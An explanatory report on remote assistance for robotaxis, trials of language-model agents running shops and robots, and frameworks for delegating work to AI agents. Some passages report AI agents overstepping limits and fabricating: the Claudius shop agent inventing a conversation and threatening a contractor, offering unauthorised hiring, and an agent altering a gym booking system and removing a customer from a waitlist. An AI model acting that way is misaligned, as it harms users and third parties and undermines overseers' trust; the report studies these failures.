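Markey's office argues that overseas assistance adds risk because the connection is slower, road rules differ and foreign law may govern the data. The concern about road rules is reasonable, although Waymo says it trains these assistants in local rules. The concern about delay is weaker, since an extra tenth of a second is small compared with the seconds an assistant takes to look at the scene and answer.

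All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often assistants step in. Waymo called the figures trade secrets. May Mobility argued that companies don't measure them in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. May Mobility's argument has some merit, because a cautious car may send more requests for help than a reckless one, and a company that had to publish its rate might be tempted to make its cars send fewer.

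But the secrecy leaves outsiders with very little evidence of how often the cars request help. If 70 assistants spent 30 seconds on each request and never paused, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. Waymo's cars were making about 400,000 trips a week, so there could have been anywhere from almost no requests to three and a half per trip.

### When every car asks at once

The example below uses Waymo's fleet size and staffing from February 2026. It assumes that every car is on the road, any assistant can answer any question, each answer takes 30 seconds, and requests arrive at a steady rate.

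Each assistant can handle 120 requests an hour, so 70 assistants can handle 8,400. If each of the 3,000 cars needs help once an hour, about 25 assistants are busy at any moment. As long as the cars run into trouble independently, the number of busy assistants will usually stay between 15 and 35 and almost never reach 70.

Now suppose a power cut makes each car send six requests an hour. The assistants then receive 18,000 requests an hour, 9,600 more than they can handle. After 15 minutes, about 2,400 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait about 17 minutes (2,400 requests ÷ 8,400 handled per hour).

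This calculation overstates the queue if a car already waiting doesn't send a second request. With that correction, about 1,200 cars would be waiting after 15 minutes, with a delay of about 9 minutes. But unusual scenes may take longer to judge. If each answer took a minute, about 1,800 cars would be waiting, with a delay of about 25 minutes.

The company would need 150 assistants to keep up with 18,000 requests an hour. Having the cars send fewer requests would be cheaper. If the cars could resolve half of these questions without an assistant, the delay after 15 minutes would fall to about a minute, but they would make some mistakes that an assistant might have caught.

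Better software can also make a surge harder to handle. Waymo told Markey that its cars were sending fewer requests for help per mile and that it would adjust staffing accordingly. Suppose ordinary requests halve and the company cuts the number of assistants on duty to 35. Ordinary days still run as smoothly as before, but in a power cut the assistants can now answer only 4,200 requests an hour.

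### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a surge in these requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

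SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gives the city's account in its record of a March 2026 hearing. It reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. That would be half of the company's national fleet, so the figure may count stops rather than separate cars. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the blackout.

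The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for first responders, and in one case the company took almost an hour to respond to the city. Waymo eventually paused its ride service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Both accounts attribute the problem to the surge in requests, but Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings includes only the successful ones. Even if 99% of attempts had succeeded, about 70 would have failed, and a single badly placed car can hold up an ambulance.

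Before Waymo published its account, Smith, a legal scholar, suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the cars might have lost their connection or rejected the advice, or the company might have managed the queue badly. Waymo's account best fits the last of these. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. When that happens, answering requests in the order they arrive is a mistake. If nine cars are stuck behind a tenth and assistants answer the nine first, they do four and a half minutes of work without getting any car moving.

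Waymo has since started giving its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and started prioritising urgent problems. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests when it had far fewer cars. An approval step that works for 50 machines may fail for 3,000, so a deployer should recalculate the queue whenever the fleet grows.

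At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked the roads, its ratio of assistants to operating vehicles, or when it would have more capacity.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required other traffic to stop. A vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

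An empty Waymo car coming toward a stopped school bus was the first vehicle to stop. It asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved off, and there was no crash.

Until the assistant replied, the Waymo had behaved better than most of the traffic around it.

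Markey's report cites this case to question the companies' assurance that their vehicles will ignore dangerous advice. Markey also asks whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the assistant was in Michigan and the bus was still loading when the car drove past. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. It is much harder for the car to reject a wrong answer when it has asked about something it could not identify, such as the meaning of a flashing light. The final check therefore probably protects better against advice that would cause a collision than against this kind of mistake.

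One remedy is to require more confirmation to release a car than to hold it. If an assistant confirms that the bus is loading, the car should wait. If the assistant says it isn't, a second assistant could check before the car moves. If each wrongly clears the car once in 200 cases, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so once in 40,000. But they would be looking at the same video, so glare that misleads one could easily mislead the other. Second opinions also lengthen the queue, so the company should reserve them for questions where a mistake could kill someone.

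By January, the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents in which Waymo cars failed to stop properly for its buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Waymo's chief safety officer replied that none had involved a collision and that he was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. He may be right, given what the other drivers did on 12 January. Waymo had told regulators in December about a recall of 3,067 vehicles to update their software, but the problem continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another case on 25 March. The NTSB describes wrong remote advice only in the 12 January case, so the others may have had different causes.

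### Is an assistant a driver?

Waymo says its assistants only advise the car, which handles all real-time driving, avoids collisions without help and can reject any suggestion. The company also cites a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, a German certification firm, which found that Waymo's practices matched the industry's guidance on remote assistance.

Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being in charge of the driving isn't the same as doing all of it. A remote assistant who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of a driver's job. Waymo describes the advice as just one additional input, but Koopman points out that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just an input. He thinks the question is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together.

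Waymo is right that its assistants don't steer the cars, and this matters for cybersecurity and delay. But Koopman has the better argument about how to judge safety, because a test of the car alone in Austin would have shown it stopping for the bus. The failure occurred only after a person answered the car's question.

Waymo's best safety evidence also covers the cars and their human helpers together, since the cars could call for help throughout. Over 127 million miles, the company reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is a good argument for the whole system in ordinary conditions, though the data comes from the company and doesn't measure how often a stalled car delays an ambulance.

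### How many people are enough?

California considered a fixed ratio. An early version of Senate Bill 1246 required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) records a change to one for every five. A fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 people under the first version and 600 under the second. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from the office of Senator Cortese, the bill's author, presented the bill as a way to stop one person from monitoring dozens of vehicles without accountability.

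Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that a ratio of assistants to vehicles ignores how often the vehicles ask for help. Such a ratio also ignores fleet size. Suppose each car asks once an hour, each answer takes 30 seconds, and the company accepts that simultaneous requests will exceed the number of assistants 0.2% of the time. A fleet of 30 cars needs 2 assistants, or one for every 15 cars. A fleet of 3,000 needs about 40, or one for every 75, because random peaks in requests are smaller relative to the average in a large fleet.

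That saving disappears when all the cars have the same problem at once. A strict ratio would guarantee spare staff for such a day, but most of them would have nothing to do the rest of the year.

Deployers would do better to set staffing by the worst plausible event. They would estimate how many requests a power cut, network failure or faulty update would produce, then calculate how long each machine would wait. Smith and a colleague have called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed assistants and retrieval crews. Zoox's letter describes other useful measures for when its assistants are overloaded: bringing in more of them, transferring requests to another centre or reducing the number of robotaxis available.

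The final version of the bill became law on 30 September 2026, and the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) mentions no ratio. The law requires enough communications capacity for the greatest number of simultaneous remote sessions, but that may not guarantee enough people, since a line can be open with nobody free to answer it. Companies must also send local technicians to incidents and tell cities immediately if a fleet-wide failure may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency crews.

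These rules start in July 2028. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. Losing permission to operate is a much more serious threat than the fine, which on its own is a weak reason to hire more assistants. Keeping 80 extra people on duty around the clock at $30 an hour would cost about $21 million a year, while fines for three blocking vehicles would total at most $30,000.

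Another California law, AB 1777, lets police issue citations to the makers of driverless cars and provides for electronic boundaries that keep the cars away from emergencies (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*). Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance. He asked NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to investigate and was drafting a bill (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*). In July 2026, NHTSA demanded that companies find ways to stop their vehicles from interfering with first responders (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

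### What machines do while they wait

Long queues matter much less if the machines can wait somewhere safe. Several companies told Markey that their cars pull over or come to a safe stop if they lose contact with an assistant. But during the San Francisco blackout, cars were stopped in junctions and traffic lanes while the assistants worked through the backlog.

Smith argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. He thinks a car that waits for help by pausing in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, may belong in Level 3 of SAE's scale rather than Level 4. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4.

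A deployer can test the machines' fallback plan by leaving all their requests unanswered for an hour and recording where they end up. The test should include the whole fleet, because a plan that works for one machine may fail for 20. For example, a hospital might have 20 robots that each go to the nearest parking bay when they lose their wireless link. If the whole network fails and there are only 12 bays, eight robots will be left in the corridors. The hospital would then need more bays, fewer robots or porters who know how to release the brakes.

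### Choosing the assistants and checking their work

The new California law requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The bill distinguished remote driving from remote assistance, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), so Waymo can probably keep its assistants in the Philippines.

A driving licence is a reasonable minimum, but it doesn't show that someone can recognise a school bus's stop arm on a video screen. Waymo tests its assistants on each type of request and recertifies them every six months. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification until they have retrained. This removes careless assistants quickly, but it may also discourage assistants from reporting their own errors.

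Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's take 10 minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Because attention declines over time, May Mobility's schedule looks safer, but neither company has published error rates that would show whether it is.

The most useful figures to disclose would be how long machines wait for an answer, how many answers are wrong, and how often a crew has to retrieve a machine, all of which would be harder to misread than a raw count of requests. California's quarterly reports will cover technicians' response times, obstructions and fleet-wide failures, but the summary of the law doesn't mention waiting times for remote advice or wrong answers. A warehouse or hospital that leases robots can ask for both figures in its contract, and can require the supplier to show what happens when every robot asks for help at once.

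## How have language-model agents done in physical jobs?

Several companies have given physical jobs to general-purpose language models, the kind that also write emails and computer code, rather than to specialized software like the kind that drives robotaxis. The jobs include running a shop, setting up a robot dog, delivering butter and choosing experiments for a laboratory. Most of the evidence comes from companies that make or test the models, and most of the trials are small, but the companies describe many of the failures in detail.

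### A fridge with a manager

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages. It requested physical labour by email, and Andon Labs employees restocked the shop. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

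Anthropic reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused orders for sensitive items, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it told customers to send money to an account it had made up. An employee questioned why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent announced it would end discount codes, but started offering them again within days.

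On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It went back to normal after inventing a meeting in which security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not work out what had triggered it. Nobody was hurt, but an agent with the power to dismiss its restocking contractor might have done so because of the invented conversation and left the shelves empty.

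### A checklist and a second agent

The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added machines in New York and London. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect customers' money before ordering. It still couldn't pay for anything itself, so every purchase had to go through a person, and people still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves.

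Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, and its staff grew tired of haggling, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from a better model.

Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Both agents used the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses, so the second was a poor check on the first. A third agent that only designed and ordered merchandise was more useful, probably because it took over part of the work.

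Customers could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour. The offer was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. It was also the shop's most worrying mistake for safety, because an untrained office worker might have confronted a thief.

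Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom. The reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

### A shop open to the public

Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 10 April 2026, with an agent called Luna as its manager. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. The local television station KTVU reports in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire, according to Andon Labs' account, which Blooloop quotes.

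The staff do the physical work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

KTVU reported that within two weeks, Luna had made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Shop Association adds that Luna set up no window displays and had too many toilet seat covers. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. These reports cover only the opening weeks, so they are better evidence about Luna's early mistakes than about whether an agent can run a profitable shop.

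It is also unclear how much Luna does alone. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs describes the company's shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers, according to Fortune (2026). But Luna told Sherwood News that a board of advisers at Andon Labs helps it "with certain things". An agent's description of its own job is weak evidence, as Claudius's imaginary security meeting showed. If the advisers do step in, they would deserve some of the credit for any profit, and an outsider would need a record of each intervention to judge how well the agent had done.

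### Setting up a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none with much robot experience, into two teams and asked each team to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. The teams first used the manufacturer's handheld controller, then wrote their own control program, and finally tried to make the robot find and fetch the ball by itself.

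In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Most of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors, where much of the advice online was wrong. The organisers eventually gave the other team a hint, which probably narrowed the gap. But all the participants normally used Claude every day, so the team without it may have been slower than people who had never relied on it.

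The most dangerous moment came from a human error. The team using Claude told its robot to move at 1 metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than 5 metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. A 2-metre limit on any single movement would have prevented the near miss without the people or the AI model being any cleverer.

Less than a year later, Anthropic repeated the trial with no human team. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction, and approved commands and each move to the next task. The model available in 2025 could not do the tasks alone and got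 stuck connecting to the robot.

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People could do this with the handheld controller after some practice, because they saw the ball drift and adjusted the next push. The large gain in speed therefore came from installing and programming the robot, which a deployer does occasionally, and much less from the work the robot would do all day.

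### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could direct a household robot. The robot was small and wheeled, with a tray but no arms, so that poor gripping couldn't affect the results. Conventional software handled mapping and obstacle avoidance. The model could take photos, consult a map, drive, turn, wait and send messages.

The researchers ran five narrow tasks, such as working out which delivery bag contained butter, and one complete delivery with a 15-minute limit. Each model had five attempts at each task. Three people controlled the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

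| | Average | Complete delivery | Noticing that the customer had moved | Waiting for the customer to take the butter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 23% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

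Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11, so the ranking of the best models means little. The messaging system may have caused some of the failures on the waiting task, since people had trouble with it too (the paper gives their score as 67% in one place and 50% in another). But these problems are too small to explain the gap between Gemini's 40% and the 95% that people scored overall.

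Many failures were lapses in simple courtesy. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove off to its charger six seconds later. Others came from poor navigation, with models picking points in a straight line towards the kitchen and ignoring the walls. Opus 4.1 got the best score on a task that limited each movement to 4 metres, but the researchers put this down to luck, because the robot drifted round a corner after repeated failures.

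Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically to reason about the physical world, did worse than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. ER 1.5 may have been a smaller model, so the result doesn't show that such training is useless.

Some models directed the robot down stairs. This stopped once the instructions included the fact that the robot had wheels, but a model could still mistake stairs for a ramp. In one case, the model tried to warn people about some stairs, drove closer to photograph them and went over the edge. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody can list every such fact about a machine in its instructions. A sensor that detects a drop and cuts the drive to the wheels would work whether or not the model recognised the stairs.

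### Giving models different kinds of control

All the models in *Butter-Bench* date from 2025. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an update. Its wider set of tests put newer models in several robot bodies, mostly in simulation, and varied how much of the control the model had to do itself.

Models did worst when they had to direct every movement. They succeeded between 0% and 5.5% of the time at kitchen tasks with a simulated arm, such as putting a plate on the stove. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. Performance was this low even though the simulation paused while each model generated its commands. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would require about 83 commands a second, but ordinary models produce one every few seconds.

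Language-model agents did much better when supervising a neural network already trained to move the arm. But on tasks the network had been trained on, every language model made the results worse than when the network worked alone. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the most capable models in the tests, overrode good movements too often. On three new tasks that the network could never complete alone, the best supervisors helped. Deployers should therefore compare the combined system with the simpler controller alone before assuming that a capable supervisor improves the results.

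Small pieces of information sometimes helped more than extra thinking. A cursor that reported which object it pointed at and how far away the object was raised Mythos Preview's success on ten of the arm tasks from 6% to 32%. A compass helped every model that guided a walking robot.

The models had more trouble with the real robot dog than one might expect from these scores. The researchers asked models to walk it once round the office corridors, and every one failed. Some missed turnings, and others turned the wrong way and went back. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was safely to the left, then walked the robot into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and charged at the door until somebody stopped it. A separate obstacle detector might have kept the robot from hitting the bin, but not necessarily from charging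 at the glass.

### Choosing experiments for laboratory robots

GPT-5 had more success in a laboratory that was already automated. OpenAI connected the model to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, and asked it to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This process makes proteins in a mixture of chemicals and cell parts, without growing living cells.

GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. SynBioBeta reports that GPT-5 had internet access, data-analysis software and earlier results, and that the work took six months. The robots tested more than 36,000 different mixtures over six rounds, according to *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40%*. The companies' paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports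 that the final recipe cost 40% less per gram of protein than the best previous one and produced 27% more protein per litre.

The paper credits the automated laboratory with designing and running the experiments, analysing the data and forming new hypotheses. This list doesn't include supplying the chemicals or repairing the robots, so people presumably still did those jobs.

The job suited a language model unusually well. A bad guess wasted only a tiny amount of liquid, the machines measured the outcome, and GPT-5 didn't have to deal with customers pressing for discounts. It also had thousands of chances to learn from its mistakes, whereas an agent in a warehouse can't be allowed thousands of collisions while it learns.

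The 40% figure compares the new recipe with earlier published work, not with what scientists or an ordinary optimisation program would have achieved using the same robots and the same 36,000 mixtures. *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, attributes the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data across many hypotheses, not to being cleverer than scientists.

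Ginkgo acknowledged in an announcement carried by ManufacturingTomorrow that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed. But the company put the improved mixture on sale, so other laboratories can test it, which makes the claim easier to check than most of the claims about shops and robots.

### Which failures are newer models fixing?

| Failure | Signs of progress | What still goes wrong | A limit outside the model |
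|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment of people | Fewer discounts and free items in the shop's second phase | Customers could still persuade the agents to make bad deals | A minimum price that the till enforces |
| Losing track during long jobs | Newer models recover better from recent mistakes | Robots lose their place in a corridor | Separate software that records the robot's position and the state of the job |
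| Weak spatial reasoning | Newer models extract more from images and reach objects more often | No model completed the office loop | Conventional route planning and a scanner that stops the robot |
| Mechanical limits | Pretrained movement skills help a great deal | Language models react too slowly to balance a robot | A fast controller, and sensors for drops and contact |

Models are improving fastest at technical tasks with a clear result, such as connecting to a sensor. Their gullibility may be harder to fix. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions the way "a friend who just wants to be nice" would. A more capable model could be better at finding reasons to say yes. Better instructions reduced the giveaways, but a till that blocks sales below cost would work even when a customer found a new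 argument.

Agents have had more than one kind of problem on long jobs. An early version of the butter robot, running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, repeatedly failed to dock with its charger as its battery ran down, then produced pages of nonsense, including a musical about docking. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with newer models. But when Berman and colleagues deleted most of a newer model's record of a job, its performance usually stayed about the same and sometimes improved, which suggests that the models were relying mainly on the last few steps. Deployers therefore can't count on an agent to act at 4 p.m. on a 9 a.m. message that an aisle is closed, even if the message is still in its records.

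Language models may make fewer spatial mistakes as they improve, and a compass or a map can help in the meantime. But a better model can't remove a robot's mechanical limits. If a robot has wheels and can't climb stairs, the model can only learn to avoid them.

### When does a demonstration count as evidence?

Opus 4.7 completed its robot-dog tasks in all three trials, which shows it could do them, but a system with a one-in-three chance of failing each trial would still pass all three about 30% of the time. Berman and colleagues ran the real robot dog too few times to establish a reliable success rate, and they chose which runs to describe. Those runs are still useful as warnings, because a single robot charging at a glass door shows that this can happen.

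Videos from robot makers call for more caution. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed robots in factories, warehouses and homes for the research organisation Epoch AI. They found clips sped up to ten times, and many demonstrations that never showed the robot with a new object or in a new room. A video of the household robot Neo watering plants did not appear to show it working autonomously. Loki Robotics said its cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, but that people had driven them remotely in many unusual situations.

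Sustained work for paying customers is better evidence than an edited clip, which can leave out dull days and awkward towels. DYNA Robotics, which uses models trained for robots, folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. That failure rate lets a buyer plan for rework, since somebody had to refold about 2,000 towels. However, the figures come from the company, and the towels were simple and uniform.

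Even that record would not apply to a different job. Rivière and Denain concluded that buyers shouldn't assume a robot can handle new objects or places unless someone has shown it doing so. A hotel that wants its shirts folded should ask for a trial with its own shirts in its own laundry, and for a count of how often a person had to help.

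## What would it mean to hire an AI agent?

If the hotel's trial shows that the robot folds shirts reliably, the hotel still has to decide what the robot may do without asking, who will manage it, and who will take it out of service if something goes wrong. Employers settle similar questions when they hire a person. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, compares introducing an AI agent to onboarding an employee. The comparison applies only to the structure of the process, because an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to protect.

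### What a deployer hands over

A warehouse is a harder case than a laundry. Suppose its managers want a wheeled robot to patrol the aisles at night, looking for bent racking, leaks, blocked fire exits and overheating battery chargers. An AI agent would plan each patrol, decide what needs a closer look and order small replacement parts.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a series of decisions about who does a task. These decisions also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, set roles and limits, clarify the purpose and establish trust between the parties. The framework draws on research into human organisations and is a proposal rather than a tested system.

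The warehouse can give an agent a task and the authority to do it, but an agent can't be legally accountable. IMDA, the Singapore regulator, therefore holds that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable. If the robot drives past a bent upright and the rack later collapses, the warehouse can't excuse itself by saying inspection was the robot's job. A named person has to take on the responsibility that a human inspector would have accepted with the job.

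The World Economic Forum also separates authority, which is what an agent has permission to do, from autonomy, which is how much it decides for itself about how to do it. A robot that follows a fixed route with keys to every room has a lot of authority and little autonomy, while one that plans its own way around a single empty aisle has little authority and a lot of autonomy. The warehouse operator can restrict either one, but limits on authority are usually easier to enforce.

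Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics that affect how to delegate a task. The examples apply them to the warehouse.

| Characteristic | Easier to delegate | Harder to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Photograph one fire exit | Plan a whole night's patrol around closed aisles |
| Criticality | Count empty pallets | Decide whether a bent rack can still hold its load |
| Uncertainty | Patrol the same aisles every night | Inspect the yard after a storm |
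| Duration | A ten-minute check | A survey that lasts a month |
| Cost | One photograph per bay | A laser scan of every beam |
| Resources needed | A camera | A camera, a lift and someone to hold a door |
| Constraints | An empty building | A night shift at work, with rooms where nobody may film |
| Ease of verification | Read a temperature that a second sensor also measures | Report that a weld has no hidden cracks |
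| Reversibility | File a repair request | Throw away a pallet of food as spoiled |
| Context needed | Read a gauge | Judge whether a noise is unusual for an old conveyor |
| Subjectivity | Report whether a door is open | Report whether an aisle is tidy enough |

The framework's most useful rule is contract-first decomposition, Tomašev and colleagues' term for delegating a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If nobody can, the delegator keeps dividing the task until someone can check each piece. "Make sure the racking is safe" fails this test. The warehouse could replace it with "photograph every upright, measure how far each one leans, and report any that leans more than the maker allows".

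Dividing a task in this way can also lose part of it. The robot might photograph and measure every upright correctly while a bolt corrodes behind a plate, out of any camera's view. All the pieces would pass their checks, but the rack would still be unsafe. For physical work, the deployer therefore needs to identify what the pieces leave out and assign it to a person.

### Old management problems in a new form

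Economists call it a principal-agent problem when someone delegates a task to a person whose aims differ from their own. A human inspector paid by the bay might glance at each one and go home early. An AI agent wouldn't rush in order to leave early, but if it is told to inspect as many bays as possible before 5 a.m., it may drive at full speed and take blurred photographs. The warehouse would do better to measure how many real defects the agent finds.

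GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an incident in which an AI agent altered an Australian gym's booking system so that its user could reserve classes outside the permitted period. The agent also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't explicitly approved and the agent couldn't reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites the incident to illustrate the risk of specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. In a warehouse, the equivalent might be a robot that clears a blocked fire exit by pushing the boxes into the next aisle.

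Span of control is the number of workers that one manager can supervise well. Suppose the night manager has an hour to review the robots' findings, each robot reports 10 a night, and each finding takes two minutes to review. She can supervise three robots. If a dirty lens causes enough false alarms to triple one robot's reports, that robot alone takes up her whole hour. The span therefore depends on how much checking the work needs, and it should be narrower when a missed finding could bring down a rack.

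An authority gradient is a difference in rank or experience large enough to stop people from speaking up. The term comes from aviation, where it describes errors that happen because someone junior doesn't challenge someone senior. A language model may have a similar problem, because its training rewards following instructions. If a supervisor sends the robot down an aisle that its sensors show is flooded, the agent may comply without objecting. The gradient can also run the other way, as when a new night worker follows an odd request from the agent because it seems to come from management.

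People who accept an authority carry out some of its instructions without thinking about them. The range of instructions they treat this way is called their zone of indifference. An instruction to move a barrier out of a warehouse aisle is usually harmless, but it could be dangerous if the barrier is guarding an open hatch. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is allowed but ambiguous in its context, and then to question it or ask a person to verify it. They don't say how often an agent should do this. If an agent questioned every request to move a barrier, staff would soon get used to answering yes, so the warehouse should also fix the barrier to the floor while the hatch is open.

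Transaction costs are the costs of arranging and checking work, on top of the cost of the work itself. Suppose a warehouse pays £60 for a technician's patrol, while a robot's patrol costs £10 to run and £15 for someone to review the photographs, a saving of £35. If mapping the site, testing the robot and negotiating contracts cost £5,000, the warehouse recovers that money after about 143 patrols. That takes less than five months at one patrol a night, but nearly three years at one a week.

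Checking an AI agent's work can also cost more than having a person do the job. Suppose an engineer charges £400 for the yearly structural inspection, but £450 to check the robot's images and revisit every doubtful joint. Having the engineer do the inspection would be cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues expect this for high-consequence tasks in general, because careful monitoring adds to the cost of using an AI agent.

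### Describing the job and choosing a candidate

Before writing a job description, the warehouse should ask whether it needs an agent. The World Economic Forum suggests asking whether someone can define success without specifying every step. If the robot will take the same photographs from the same spots every night, a fixed program would do the job more predictably. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies add that an organisation may be able to shrink or drop a low-value process instead of automating it.

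The counterpart of a job description is a role document, a written record of the agent's job, limits, permissions and responsible manager. The World Economic Forum proposes a detailed version, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, with seven parts:

- the agent's identity, purpose and limits
- the workflow, people, systems and data around it
- what it may do, and which consequential events need a checkpoint
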